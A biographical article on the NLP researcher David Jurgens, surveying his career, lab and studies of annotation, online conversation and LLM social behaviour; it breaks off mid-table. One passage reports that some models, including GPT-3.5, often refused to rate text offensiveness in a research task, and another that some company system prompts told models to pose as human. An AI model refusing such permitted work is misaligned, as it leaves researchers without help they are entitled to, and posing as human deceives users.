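# David Jurgens: career, research and views on AI alignment

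## Career, research group and honors

David Jurgens is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies how people use language with one another. Since about 2023 he has also studied how well AI systems understand and imitate that social side of language. The School of Information's page *David Jurgens* lists him as an associate professor of information and an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science in the College of Engineering.

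His main field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with programs that handle human language, such as translation software. He also works in computational social science, which uses large datasets and computational methods to study social behavior. To learn how people comfort the bereaved, for example, a computational social scientist would be more likely to collect thousands of condolence messages from an online forum and build a program to analyze them than to interview forty people.

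Programs of this kind usually learn from annotators, who label text (for example, as offensive or polite) so that researchers can train or test models on the labels. Annotators often disagree, and Jurgens has been working on how to interpret their disagreement since at least 2013.

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values. Jurgens came to alignment fairly late, after more than a decade of research on word meanings and then on social media. The word "alignment" first appears in the titles of his invited talks in May 2024.

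### From word senses to social behavior

According to his CV, Jurgens earned two degrees from Washington University in St. Louis in 2004, a BA in philosophy and political science in May and an MS in computer science in December. His master's work, under Robert Pless, was in computer vision, and the two published a method for finding roads in aerial video.

He held a fellowship in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from September 2005 and received his PhD there in June 2014. During those years he spent three summers at Sun Microsystems Laboratories and one at Microsoft's Bing, then worked for more than two years as a visiting researcher at HRL Laboratories, an industrial research lab, and from January 2013 to February 2014 as a research scientist at Sapienza University of Rome. *David Jurgens*, a short biography on VideoLectures that dates from his next job,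 names Michael Dyer as his doctoral adviser and Roberto Navigli as the researcher he worked under in Rome.

His thesis, *Making the Most of It*, was about word sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word applies in a given sentence, such as whether "paper" means a material, a newspaper or a scholarly article. Programs learned this from sentences that people had labeled, but there were only tens to low hundreds of those per word. Jurgens wrote two algorithms that infer a word's senses from unlabeled examples, and showed that adding a little labeled data to these significantly outperformed a leading system trained on the same labeled data alone. He also devised a cheaper way to collect labels from untrained online workers. Finally, to study cases where two annotators choose different senses for the same use of a word, he built what was then the largest collection of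 sense labels with the ambiguous cases explicitly marked.

His interest in annotators is the thread that leads to his later research, and an early paper shows how he went about it. Many earlier studies had made annotators pick exactly one sense for each use of a word. Jurgens (2013), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, dropped that rule. He hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, let them give weight to several senses at once, and compared three ways of asking:

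- **Rating.** Workers scored every sense of the word from 1 (does not apply) to 5 (matches exactly).
- **Select and rate.** Ten workers ticked the senses that applied, and ten workers then rated only the senses with at least three votes.
- **MaxDiff.** Workers saw three or four senses at a time and marked the best and the worst match. Jurgens computed each sense's rating from the number of times it came out best minus the number of times it came out worst.

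The test material came from an earlier study by Katrin Erk and colleagues, in which three annotators in a controlled setting rated 50 sentences for each of eight words. Jurgens measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and averages 0 when they label at random.

MaxDiff did best. Jurgens tried it on seven of the words. On five of them, the untrained workers agreed with one another more than Erk's annotators had, and on the other two they agreed slightly less. For the verb "win", alpha rose from 0.072 to 0.295. Ratings on the 1-to-5 scale mostly produced less agreement than Erk's annotators had. Jurgens guessed that untrained people find it easier to compare senses than to build a mental scale of how well each one fits.

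He then checked whether a different crowd would give the same answers. He split the workers at random into two equal groups, pooled the answers within each group, compared the two results, and repeated this fifty times. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.815 with MaxDiff, just over the 0.8 that Krippendorff recommends for claims of high agreement, and 0.409 with the 1-to-5 ratings. Individual workers still disagreed a great deal. Even with MaxDiff, their alpha for the word "different" was only 0.220. But the experiment shows that the form of a question changes how much people seem to disagree, so it is risky to treat every disagreement as a mistake.

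In 2013 Jurgens studied the word and the task as possible causes of disagreement among annotators. His group now studies the annotators as well. In 2025 Jonathan Ivey, Susan Gauch and Jurgens published NUTMEG, a method for finding the correct label when whole groups of annotators systematically disagree.

Jurgens moved gradually from studying words to studying people. While still a doctoral student, he worked with Tsai-Ching Lu on recurring patterns in how Wikipedia editors interact, and published a method for using social ties to infer where members of an online community live. After UCLA, his research focused more on people. He was a postdoctoral scholar in Derek Ruths's Network Dynamics Lab at McGill University from June 2014 to July 2015, where his papers covered exercise habits in online populations and the organizations that hold Twitter accounts. He then held a second postdoctoral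 position at Stanford University from August 2015 to August 2017, in its NLP group and in SNAP, a group that studies networks. There he joined a study of the language in police body-camera footage. He also worked with Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky on programs that identify the language of a text, and on making them work for people who write in dialect.

Michigan's School of Information hired Jurgens as an assistant professor in August 2017. In August 2023 the university promoted him to associate professor and gave him a joint post in computer science. He taught the school's NLP course every year from 2018 to 2024, usually with 75 to 125 students, and in fall 2024 he taught a course on how to use AI effectively.

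### The Blablablab

Jurgens runs the Bringing together Language and Behavior for Large-scale Analytical Breakthroughs Laboratory, or Blablablab, at Michigan. It belongs to both the School of Information and the computer science department. He admits roughly one PhD student a year, so undergraduates, master's students and visitors do a good deal of the research. As a sophomore, for instance, Naitian Zhou did the work for a 2020 paper on condolence and empathy in online communities.

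The lab's website groups current projects under three themes. "Social reasoning" covers how people think about social situations and how their language changes between them. "Information ecosystems" covers how news spreads across social groups, languages and media, and for this theme the lab has produced a large collection of podcast transcripts. The third theme, "human-AI collaboration in evaluation", is the closest to the 2013 paper. Testing an NLP model requires reference answers, and the lab studies when people, AI systems or the two together can supply good ones.

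Some projects involve most of the group. In 2023 the members held a two-day "Research Jam" to together produce a study of how people in online communities match each other's writing style. The resulting paper had ten authors and won the best paper award at a workshop on social influence in conversations. A 2025 paper on what makes people answer an email has seventeen authors, and a 2026 paper on whether LLMs can play the human side of a conversation with an LLM has fifteen. Long author lists make credit hard to assign, but by the field's usual convention the first author led the work and the last author supervised it. Jurgens is the last author on all three papers.

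The lab also gives away its tools. The best-known tool from its annotation work is Potato, short for "portable text annotation tool", a program researchers use to set up labeling tasks. A 2022 paper with Jiaxin Pei as first author introduced it. Jurgens, Michael Chen and Lina Iyer presented version 2.0 in 2026. This version offers AI assistance during annotation and can show what a web-browsing AI agent did, with one screenshot per step and the clicks marked, so that a person can judge each step. Other packages estimate how intimate a question is, how certain a scientific statement sounds, or the demographic makeup of a group of social media users. The lab restricts one dataset, 100 million online conversations with labels for gender, to non-commercial research because of concern for the privacy of the people in it.

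### Students and collaborators

Pei, who names Jurgens as his doctoral adviser, worked in the lab on intimacy in language and on how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In August 2026 he became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, as its iSchool announced in *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool's Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026). His current research includes the question of whom a commercial AI agent serves. He and his collaborators examined the standing instructions that companies give their deployed models and found some instructions to collect too much personal information or pose as human.

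Minje Choi was the first doctoral student to graduate from the lab, in August 2023. Jurgens advised him jointly with Daniel Romero, a Michigan colleague. Jurgens and Romero also share a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant on how social relationships shape communication. Choi and Pei were joint first authors of an early test of LLMs' social knowledge. Choi then took a postdoctoral position at Georgia Tech.

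Hua Shen joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2023 and led the literature review that argues for two-way alignment between people and AI. According to NYU Shanghai's *Hua Shen*, she then held another postdoctoral position at the University of Washington and is now an assistant professor of computer science at NYU Shanghai, where her research still focuses on two-way alignment. She started there in fall 2025, according to NYU Shanghai's *News*. Shivani Kumar joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher in May 2024 and leads its work on moral reasoning across languages and on cooperation between LLM agents.

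Among the faculty, Dallas Card advises the doctoral student Ben Litterer jointly with Jurgens, and the three built the podcast collection together. Rada Mihalcea has worked with Jurgens since a 2019 study of how different cultures see social roles, and she also co-authored Shen's review. Misha Teplitskiy works with Jurgens on the study of science itself. The University Record's *AIIM awards 86 research teams for innovative uses of AI* includes one of their projects, with the doctoral student Hong Chen, on how accurately scholars report the research they cite.

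### Honors, service and funding

The body-camera study, whose first author was Rob Voigt, won Jurgens and his co-authors the two most prominent prizes on his CV: the Cozzarelli Prize, which the journal *PNAS* gives to outstanding papers it has published, and the Cialdini Prize in social psychology. In 2019 he won the best paper award at the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) with Ashwin Rajadesingan and Ramaswami Mahalingam for a large-scale study of matrimonial profiles, which measured attitudes to caste in India by how open people were to marrying outside their own caste. In 2025 Kumar and Jurgens won a best resource award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, for a dataset of moral reasoning across languages and cultures.

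As one of four program chairs of the ACL's 2026 meeting, he helped oversee reviewing and selection. In the front matter of the proceedings, ACL (2026) reports more than 12,148 submissions. The conference accepted 2,296 of them for the main program, about 19 percent, and another 2,163 for a companion publication, Findings. In a preprint from the same year, Jurgens found evidence that NLP research is moving from the main tracks of ACL conferences to general machine-learning venues.

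His largest individual grant was an NSF CAREER award, given to early-career faculty, for a project on kind and helpful behavior in online communities. Derouin (2022), in *David Jurgens receives prestigious NSF CAREER award*, gave the amount as $581,433 over five years. Jurgens's CV lists $597,983, and a later supplement could account for the difference. The plan included experiments to nudge people toward more compassion online and tools for users to track the good and bad interactions in their own feeds. Jurgens told Derouin that he was "an optimist who likes to measure things" and wanted to know whether social media does people any good.

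Most of the public funding has gone to studies of people. Besides the NSF grants, the National Institutes of Health have funded work with Michigan's School of Public Health and medical center on risk factors in reports of suicides, and IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has supported research on writing style through one of its programs.

Companies have also funded work on AI models. LG AI Research, part of the South Korean LG group, has made two joint grants to Jurgens and Mihalcea, of $200,000 and $163,636. In September 2022 Jurgens's lab announced LG funding for research on how chatbots can combine knowledge about themselves with knowledge of the world. LG staff also worked with the lab on a 2026 paper about improving LLMs by optimizing their system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before a user's request. In July 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,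 gave the lab a grant to study how to make smaller models reason better.

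## Studies of how people speak, judge and use AI

### Police stops and intimate questions

At Stanford, Jurgens joined the prize-winning study *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether police officers speak more respectfully to white drivers than to Black drivers. The researchers had transcripts of 981 traffic stops that 245 officers made in Oakland, California, in April 2014. The drivers were Black in 682 stops and white in 299, and the transcripts contained 36,738 usable officer utterances.

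To score respect, the researchers first had 70 people read 414 of the officers' utterances, each with what the driver had said just before. Without knowing the driver's race, the raters judged how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. These five ratings largely reduced to two dimensions, Respect and Formality. Raters found officers less respectful to Black drivers than to white drivers, but equally formal.

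The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the ratings from language features that a program can count. Apologies, thanks and remarks like "drive safe" raise the Respect score, while informal titles like "my man" and stumbles over words lower it. The model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, but it came about as close to the human consensus as a typical rater did. Its scores for single sentences are rough, so it is better suited to averages over thousands of sentences.

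Across all 36,738 utterances, officers scored an average of 0.05 higher in Respect when speaking to white drivers than to Black drivers, a small but clear gap (95 percent confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.08). White drivers were 57 percent more likely than Black drivers to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61 percent more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

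Voigt and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap in respect. Their main model controlled for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. They also had Oakland officers rate the severity of the offense in 869 stops. Severity did not predict respect, and the gap remained. It also remained in the 781 stops without a search or an arrest. A few extreme officers could not explain the gap either, because its size roughly followed a normal curve across the 90 officers who had stopped both Black and white drivers.

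The drivers' own behavior is harder to rule out. The gap was already there in the first 5 percent of a stop, before most drivers had said much, so their words cannot fully explain it. But Voigt and colleagues accept that what drivers say and do may contribute, and they describe the causes as unclear. The transcripts also leave out tone of voice and cover one department in one month. Other researchers can check the core results with the code and data in Stanford NLP's *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data*. Jurgens was the seventh of nine authors, and the paper credits him with contributing tools, but not with designing the research, analyzing the data or writing the text.

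Jurgens had a larger part in *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (2020), which he wrote with Pei, the first author, who was starting his PhD with Jurgens as his adviser. The study measured how intimate questions are. Two trained annotators compared 2,397 questions, mostly from Reddit, four at a time, using the MaxDiff method from Jurgens's 2013 experiment. Pei and Jurgens converted the choices into scores and used them to train RoBERTa, an early language model. The model's predictions for Reddit questions outside its training data had a correlation of 0.87 with the annotators' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were lower for questions from books (0.67), Twitter (0.66) and films (0.52). Pei and Jurgens then used the model to score 80.5 million questions from all four sources.

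On Twitter, people asked their most intimate questions of close contacts and complete strangers, and were more reserved with those in between. Psychologists had seen this offline and called it the "strangers on a train" effect, which arises because people have little to lose by being too personal with someone they will never meet again. Pei and Jurgens roughly measured the social distance involved by linking any two users who had mentioned each other and counting the links between asker and recipient. People still held back at four links apart. In all four sources, questions from men to men were the least intimate, and female novelists wrote their male characters this way too.

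On Reddit, accounts with "throwaway" or "anonymous" in their names asked more intimate questions than other accounts in the same forums. Anonymity may make people bolder, or people who already have an intimate question may open a throwaway account to ask it. This kind of data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The intimacy scores also depend on the judgments of just two annotators, which a model extended to 80.5 million questions.

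### Whose judgment a label records

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, took up the question of what changes when different people do the labeling. Jurgens was again the second of two authors. They recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 annotations from them. The dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks:

- 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were.
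- 506 people rated how polite 3,718 work emails were.
- 257 people rewrote emails to make them more polite.
- 459 people answered reading-comprehension questions, for which there is a correct answer.

Pei and Jurgens compared how different groups rated the same item. On a scale from 1 to 5, Black participants rated a comment about 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it about 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group did. Men and women did not differ significantly, although some earlier research had found a difference. Black participants also gave the emails higher politeness scores than any other racial group did, so they were not simply harsher raters. People with college degrees gave the emails lower politeness scores than people who had only finished high school.

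Background mattered even for the reading questions, where people with graduate degrees did better than those with a high school education. Pei and Jurgens connect the gaps on this task to unequal access to education. They treat differences over offensiveness or politeness as valid differences of view rather than errors.

Researchers usually collect several ratings of each item and then average them or keep the majority's answer, which hides such differences. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. If eight give it a 1 and two give it a 5, the average is 1.8. If eight give it a 2 and two give it a 1, the average is also 1.8. A model trained on the averages will treat the two comments alike, even though a fifth of the raters gave one of them the highest possible rating. If the dissenters tend to come from the same group, the model will regularly underestimate how offensive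 that group finds comments. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Pei and Jurgens took their Reddit comments from Ruddit, a dataset that already had offensiveness scores from other annotators. The new ratings by white participants correlated with the old scores at 0.66, while those by Black and Asian participants correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably mostly white. That may be right, but sample size could explain part of the gap. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population, most of those come from white people. The average for Black or Asian participants would often have been a single, noisy rating. The differences between groups on the 1-to-5 scale are firmer evidence because they do not depend on an average for each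 comment.

Those differences are also fairly modest compared with the disagreement among individuals. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness, so race or age is a poor guide to how a particular person will rate a comment.

The paper concludes that Prolific, the online platform used to recruit its participants, is a reliable source of annotations. Prolific supported the study, and Jurgens's CV lists a $10,000 grant from the company. Other researchers have since used the ratings to examine whose judgments language models reproduce, as in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024).

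### Two experiments on online conversation

In the experiments, the researchers randomly chose whose conversations to change. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues recruited a representative US sample of 680 people and randomly assigned them to groups of five on a discussion site that resembled Reddit. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups, also chosen at random, had no AI, and the others had one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table compares each tool with no AI.

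| Tool | What it offered | Share who used it | Writers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | An AI assistant in a side window | 94% | Longer comments; more willing to join online discussions | Lower ratings of the group's comments and of replies |
| Conversation starters | Ideas for how to begin a reply | 72% | Longer comments; more equal participation | Lower ratings of the group's comments and of replies |
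| Feedback | Advice on a draft | 75% | Longer comments | Lower ratings of replies |
| Suggestions | Three ready-made replies: one that agreed, one neutral, one that disagreed | 64% | Longer comments; more willing to join online discussions | More "love" reactions; slightly higher ratings of replies, on weak evidence |

So the tools mostly helped writers but made the discussion worse for readers. With the chat tool, for example, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. "Dislike" reactions increased with all four tools. Some of the effects on readers are uncertain. When Møller and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, gender, education, employment and politics, the fall in reply ratings was statistically significant only for conversation starters, at 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The falls of 0.18 points for chat and 0.09 for feedback could be due to chance. The 680 participants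 were also split into only 136 groups, and members of a group reacted to the same conversation, so their answers are less informative than those of 680 independent people would be.

It is also unclear what readers disliked. In groups with AI tools, participants suspected about 38 to 44 percent of the others of using AI, compared with 14 percent in groups without AI tools. People who had an AI tool had good reason to suspect that others were using it, and they may have rated comments lower because of that suspicion alone. Few people seem to have pasted in the AI's words, since only 13 to 16 percent of comments in the chat groups overlapped directly with its output. In written feedback, participants called the AI's text generic and impersonal. Møller and colleagues recommend that platforms label text copied straight from an AI and make the tools adapt to each writer's style.

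Møller, who had been a visiting doctoral student in Jurgens's lab, built the site and analyzed the data. Jurgens, the third of four authors, helped design the research and write the paper, which was published in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2026, according to Blablablab.

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite result for a different use of AI. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, they added AI-generated summaries to simulated social media in two experiments. Users wrote better comments but engaged less. The effect of AI on a discussion may therefore depend a good deal on whether it helps people write or helps them follow what others have written.

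The other experiment, *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026), tested on Reddit whether a reply from a bot makes people less insulting. Between November 2019 and April 2020, a classifier found 26,298 users who had posted a personal insult. The researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive one reply and left the rest alone. The bot chose at random from 35 replies the team had written, so the experiment tested automated posting, not AI-generated text. The replies followed seven strategies, including apology, confrontation, humorous images and appreciation ("We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language").

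Hemphill and colleagues state in their abstract that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults, but their results are weaker than this claim. People who received a reply were just as likely as those who did not to post another insult in the following week (an odds ratio of 1.013, where 1 means no difference). The control group averaged 1.14 insults that week, and the averages for the groups that received replies ranged from 1.17 to 1.28, depending on the type of reply.

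Only frequent insulters posted fewer insults after a reply, and even their insults did not fall as a share of their comments. According to the coefficients of the researchers' model, a reply led to about 6 percent more insults from a person who had posted none in the previous month, and about 7 percent fewer from a person for whom insults had made up a tenth of all comments. The effect changes from an increase to a decrease when insults make up about 5 percent of a person's comments. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that frequent insulters may have become less active without becoming more civil.

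They name appreciation as the best strategy, but only 269 people received it, and they acknowledge that they did not set out to formally test individual strategies. They also write that the study has no true control, since nobody received a neutral reply. The comparison with silence is still fair because assignment was random, but it cannot separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of getting any reply.

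Jurgens is the last of the four authors, but that does not necessarily mean he supervised the work, because the first author, Libby Hemphill, is also on Michigan's faculty. The two had already written a position paper in 2019 on how NLP should deal with online abuse.

### What observation and experiment each establish

Researchers cannot randomly assign a driver's race or an annotator's upbringing, so they have to observe people and then rule out other explanations one by one, as Voigt and colleagues did. Something they did not measure may still explain the results. But observation lets them study real behavior. The Oakland officers knew their cameras were on, but they were doing their ordinary work, and no researcher had set up the encounters.

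Random assignment spreads unmeasured causes across the groups by chance. If the AI groups wrote longer comments, the likely reason is the tools, not that more talkative people chose to use them. But this holds only for the situation the researchers created. Half an hour among paid strangers may not predict how people behave on a forum where they have known one another for years. The Reddit trial had a realistic setting, and its average effect was close to zero.

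Experiments also need good measurements, which often come from observational work. The classifier in the Reddit trial found only 60 percent of the insults in a test set, and such errors can make a real effect harder to detect. Voigt and colleagues suggest that analyzing footage could show how well police training works. If a department chose at random which officers to train first, it could use the Respect score to learn whether the training narrows the gap, even without knowing what caused the gap.

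## Controlled tests of how language models behave socially

Some experiments are easier to run on a language model than on a person, because a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers can repeat a question with one word changed and see whether the answer changes. Jurgens and his collaborators have used such tests to study how much models behave like people and whether they could replace people in research. Many of the models they tested are now several generations old, so the dates of the studies matter.

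### Questionnaires and assigned personas

In 2023 researchers often gave models personality tests written for people and treated the scores as the models' personalities. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, checked whether such answers are consistent. They asked 17 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), whether they agreed with each of 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, then changed the wording and asked again. Jurgens was the last of the eight authors.

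Some of the changes were trivial. When the researchers added a space after a colon in the prompt, the model Falcon-7B went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. Other changes reversed a statement's meaning, so a model with a settled view should have reversed its answer. A model that agrees with "I am talkative", for example, should disagree with both "I am not talkative" and "I am quiet". Ten of the 15 models in this test did about as well as chance or worse.

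Reversing a statement's meaning exposes models that agree with everything, a flaw that other checks miss. Such a model gives the same answers whatever the order of the options, so it looks consistent without having any view. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 out of 1 on every kind of consistency, a cutoff that Shu and colleagues chose by inspecting the results.

They also tried persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a given kind of person. Even "You are a normal person" made models less consistent on reversed statements, on average. Describing an extrovert made models more consistent on questions about extroversion but tended to make them less consistent on unrelated subjects.

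Other groups have had mixed results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an anxiety test that was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models and a personality test that was reliable and valid for eight of 18. Researchers therefore have to check whether a test's scores are meaningful for each model.

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied personas that a model is told to play. They used five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from 2024, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. Each persona was defined by a mood (happy or sad), an occupation, a set of personality traits, or a political stance. Each model filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in chats. GPT-4o then labelled the traits shown in the texts, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on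 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

They measured consistency with normalized entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n, where p(x) is the share of responses that show trait x and n is the number of possible traits. It is 0 if a model always shows the same trait and 1 if its responses are evenly split. Even a model that comes across as happy in eight responses out of ten scores 0.72. With a persona of the relevant kind, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics.

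Models also filled in traits that nobody had assigned. In Qwen 2.5 32B, which Reusens and colleagues treat as representative of the five, sad personas were more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and every occupation except economist came across as extroverted. The models had trouble playing someone careless or hostile, and where no stereotype applied, they tended to be cheerful, conscientious and agreeable.

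In chats, the models were not significantly more consistent on assigned traits than on unassigned ones, partly because a question about music, for example, rarely calls for an answer that would show a persona's politics. Even so, a persona that stays consistent on a questionnaire may hardly show in conversation.

Personas do have a detectable effect on longer records of what models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier matched posts and comments by AI agents to the right one of 43 personas 32.6 percent of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance. The classifier may have recognized a persona's favorite topics rather than a stable character. Even a stable persona can misrepresent the people it stands for. For example, a model that makes every economist an introvert is probably inaccurate.

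### Predicting a group and predicting a person

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tests models' accuracy against real people's ratings of politeness and offensiveness in POPQUORN. The final version, from 2025, covers nine models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Jurgens was again the last author.

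When the prompt did not mention identity, all nine models gave ratings closer to those of white participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. This difference may overstate the models' bias, because POPQUORN's averages for Black and Asian participants are noisier, which tends to put any prediction further from them.

Sun and colleagues then named a group in the prompt, for example by asking how offensive a Black person would find the text. This brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black participants' ratings of offensiveness but made no difference to GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings. These comparisons are sounder because the human ratings stay the same and only the prompt changes. However, some models, including GPT-3.5, often refused to give a rating, especially of offensiveness.

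*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training helps a language model predict how a particular person would label a particular text. Jurgens was the fifth of six authors. The study combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, and used them to train Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

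For new texts labeled by annotators in the training data, demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs brought no further gain. For annotators who weren't in the training data, neither demographics nor IDs helped noticeably. An ID number can't help with a new annotator, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

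Orlikowski and colleagues explained the gain from demographics by separating annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Nearly all of the gain came from the first group. If a dataset has only one Asian man aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, so the model can learn his personal habits without learning anything about older Asian men in general.

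The groups in POPQUORN do differ, but the gaps between them are small compared with the disagreement among individuals, so a model could know the group averages exactly and still gain little when it predicts one person's rating. The training experiment tested the model's predictions of individual labels and of the spread of labels on each text. It did not test predictions of a group's average, so a model might still do better at that. Results also vary between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographics helped and IDs did not, and their own data came only from US annotators.

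The method that worked best needs examples from each person, which limits its use as a replacement for survey participants. A model using it can extend what people have already said but can't supply the opinions of people nobody has surveyed.

### Standing in for the user

Companies and researchers also use models to play the human in conversations with chatbots, because recruiting real users is slow and expensive. In *Real or Robotic?* (2026; first version released in September 2024), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues tested how lifelike these simulated users are. All authors except Jurgens contributed equally and are listed in random order.

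The researchers started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A model was given a person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and had to write the person's next message or predict that the conversation would end. Nine open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 did this for 2,000 English conversations with 46 prompts, producing 828,000 responses. The researchers used 21 measures, such as length, grammar, politeness and topic, to compare these responses with what the people had written.

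The correlations were weak, but the task is also hard for people. Twelve of the authors tried it and matched the original users' grammar better than the models did, but did no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. Two people can reasonably reply to the same chatbot in different ways, so a low correlation alone does not show that a reply is robotic. The human comparison is imprecise because it uses only 293 replies.

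The models' failure to stop is clearer. About 62 percent of the real conversations ended at this point, but the models continued 87 to 99 percent of the time. The best model scored 0.21 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching real endings without false alarms. The human annotators scored 0.60, only slightly above the 0.55 expected from flipping a coin.

The models were best at imitating people who wrote as language models do, politely, at length and with few typing errors. They were better at continuing stories than at following up on programming questions. Changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model, and showing a model up to ten earlier turns did not significantly help. Results in Chinese and Russian were similar to those in English.

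For the final version, Ivey and colleagues added two newer commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did no better. They left out larger models because of cost and usage limits, so the results do not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. But a developer who tests a chatbot on simulated users like these will mostly be testing it on patient, articulate users who never leave the conversation, and may think the chatbot works better than it does.

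### Trust and cooperation

Economists study trust with a game in which one player gets $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. In a variant called the dictator game, the second player can't return anything, so comparing the two games shows how much the hope of repayment affects what the first player sends.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had models from 2022 and 2023 play the trust game and the dictator game. Jurgens was the tenth of fourteen authors. In an earlier experiment, people had sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4's trust behavior as highly aligned with people's. Both sent more in the trust game, where they could be repaid, but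 the difference was only $0.60 for GPT-4, compared with $2.40 for people. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B did not show this increase.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, examined whether a model's play in such games predicts how well a team of its copies will work together. They tested 41 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In the standard setup, ten copies of a model played six games in two groups of five. A model's average behavior across the games is its cooperative profile.

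The O-Ring game is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200 to improve their own work, and gives up one point per unit. A player's quality is the number of units they withdraw divided by 10. A group's production is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, times the product of its five members' qualities. If both groups produce at least 50, the ten players share a reward of 200.

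If everyone withdraws 6 units, the pool keeps 140 of its 200 units and each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or 54.4. The project succeeds, and each player earns 20 − 6 = 14 points. If one player withdraws only 5, that player's group produces 45.7 and all ten players lose the reward, including those in the other group, who all withdrew 6. Withdrawing more than 6 is safe but reduces earnings. If everyone withdraws 10, the project succeeds but each player earns 10 points.

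No player can gain by being the only one to move away from 6. The same is true when everyone withdraws nothing, because a single investor pays and gets no reward. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether players expect the others to invest.

Larger models generally played closer to the best outcome for everyone. Success also varied greatly by game. In the weakest-link game, where pay depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, 64 percent of play was near the best outcome, compared with only 0.5 percent in the game of sharing a common pool. Some small models chose numbers near 10 in several games regardless of the rules. That looks cooperative when the number is a level of effort and greedy when it is the amount taken from a pool, but it may be neither.

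### From games to science projects

Next, Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 simulated science projects. In each one, four teams of two or three agents analyzed an artificial dataset, built and evaluated models, and wrote a report, on a shared budget of $0.50 to $10. The tasks ranged from animal populations to faulty industrial sensors. Because the researchers had created the data, they knew the right answers. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

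The table shows how each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game behavior increases by one standard deviation. The estimates control for the other games, model size and three ability benchmarks.

| Game | Behavior measured | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort, when pay depends on the lowest effort of all ten | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool | Amount taken from a pool whose remainder triples and is shared | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
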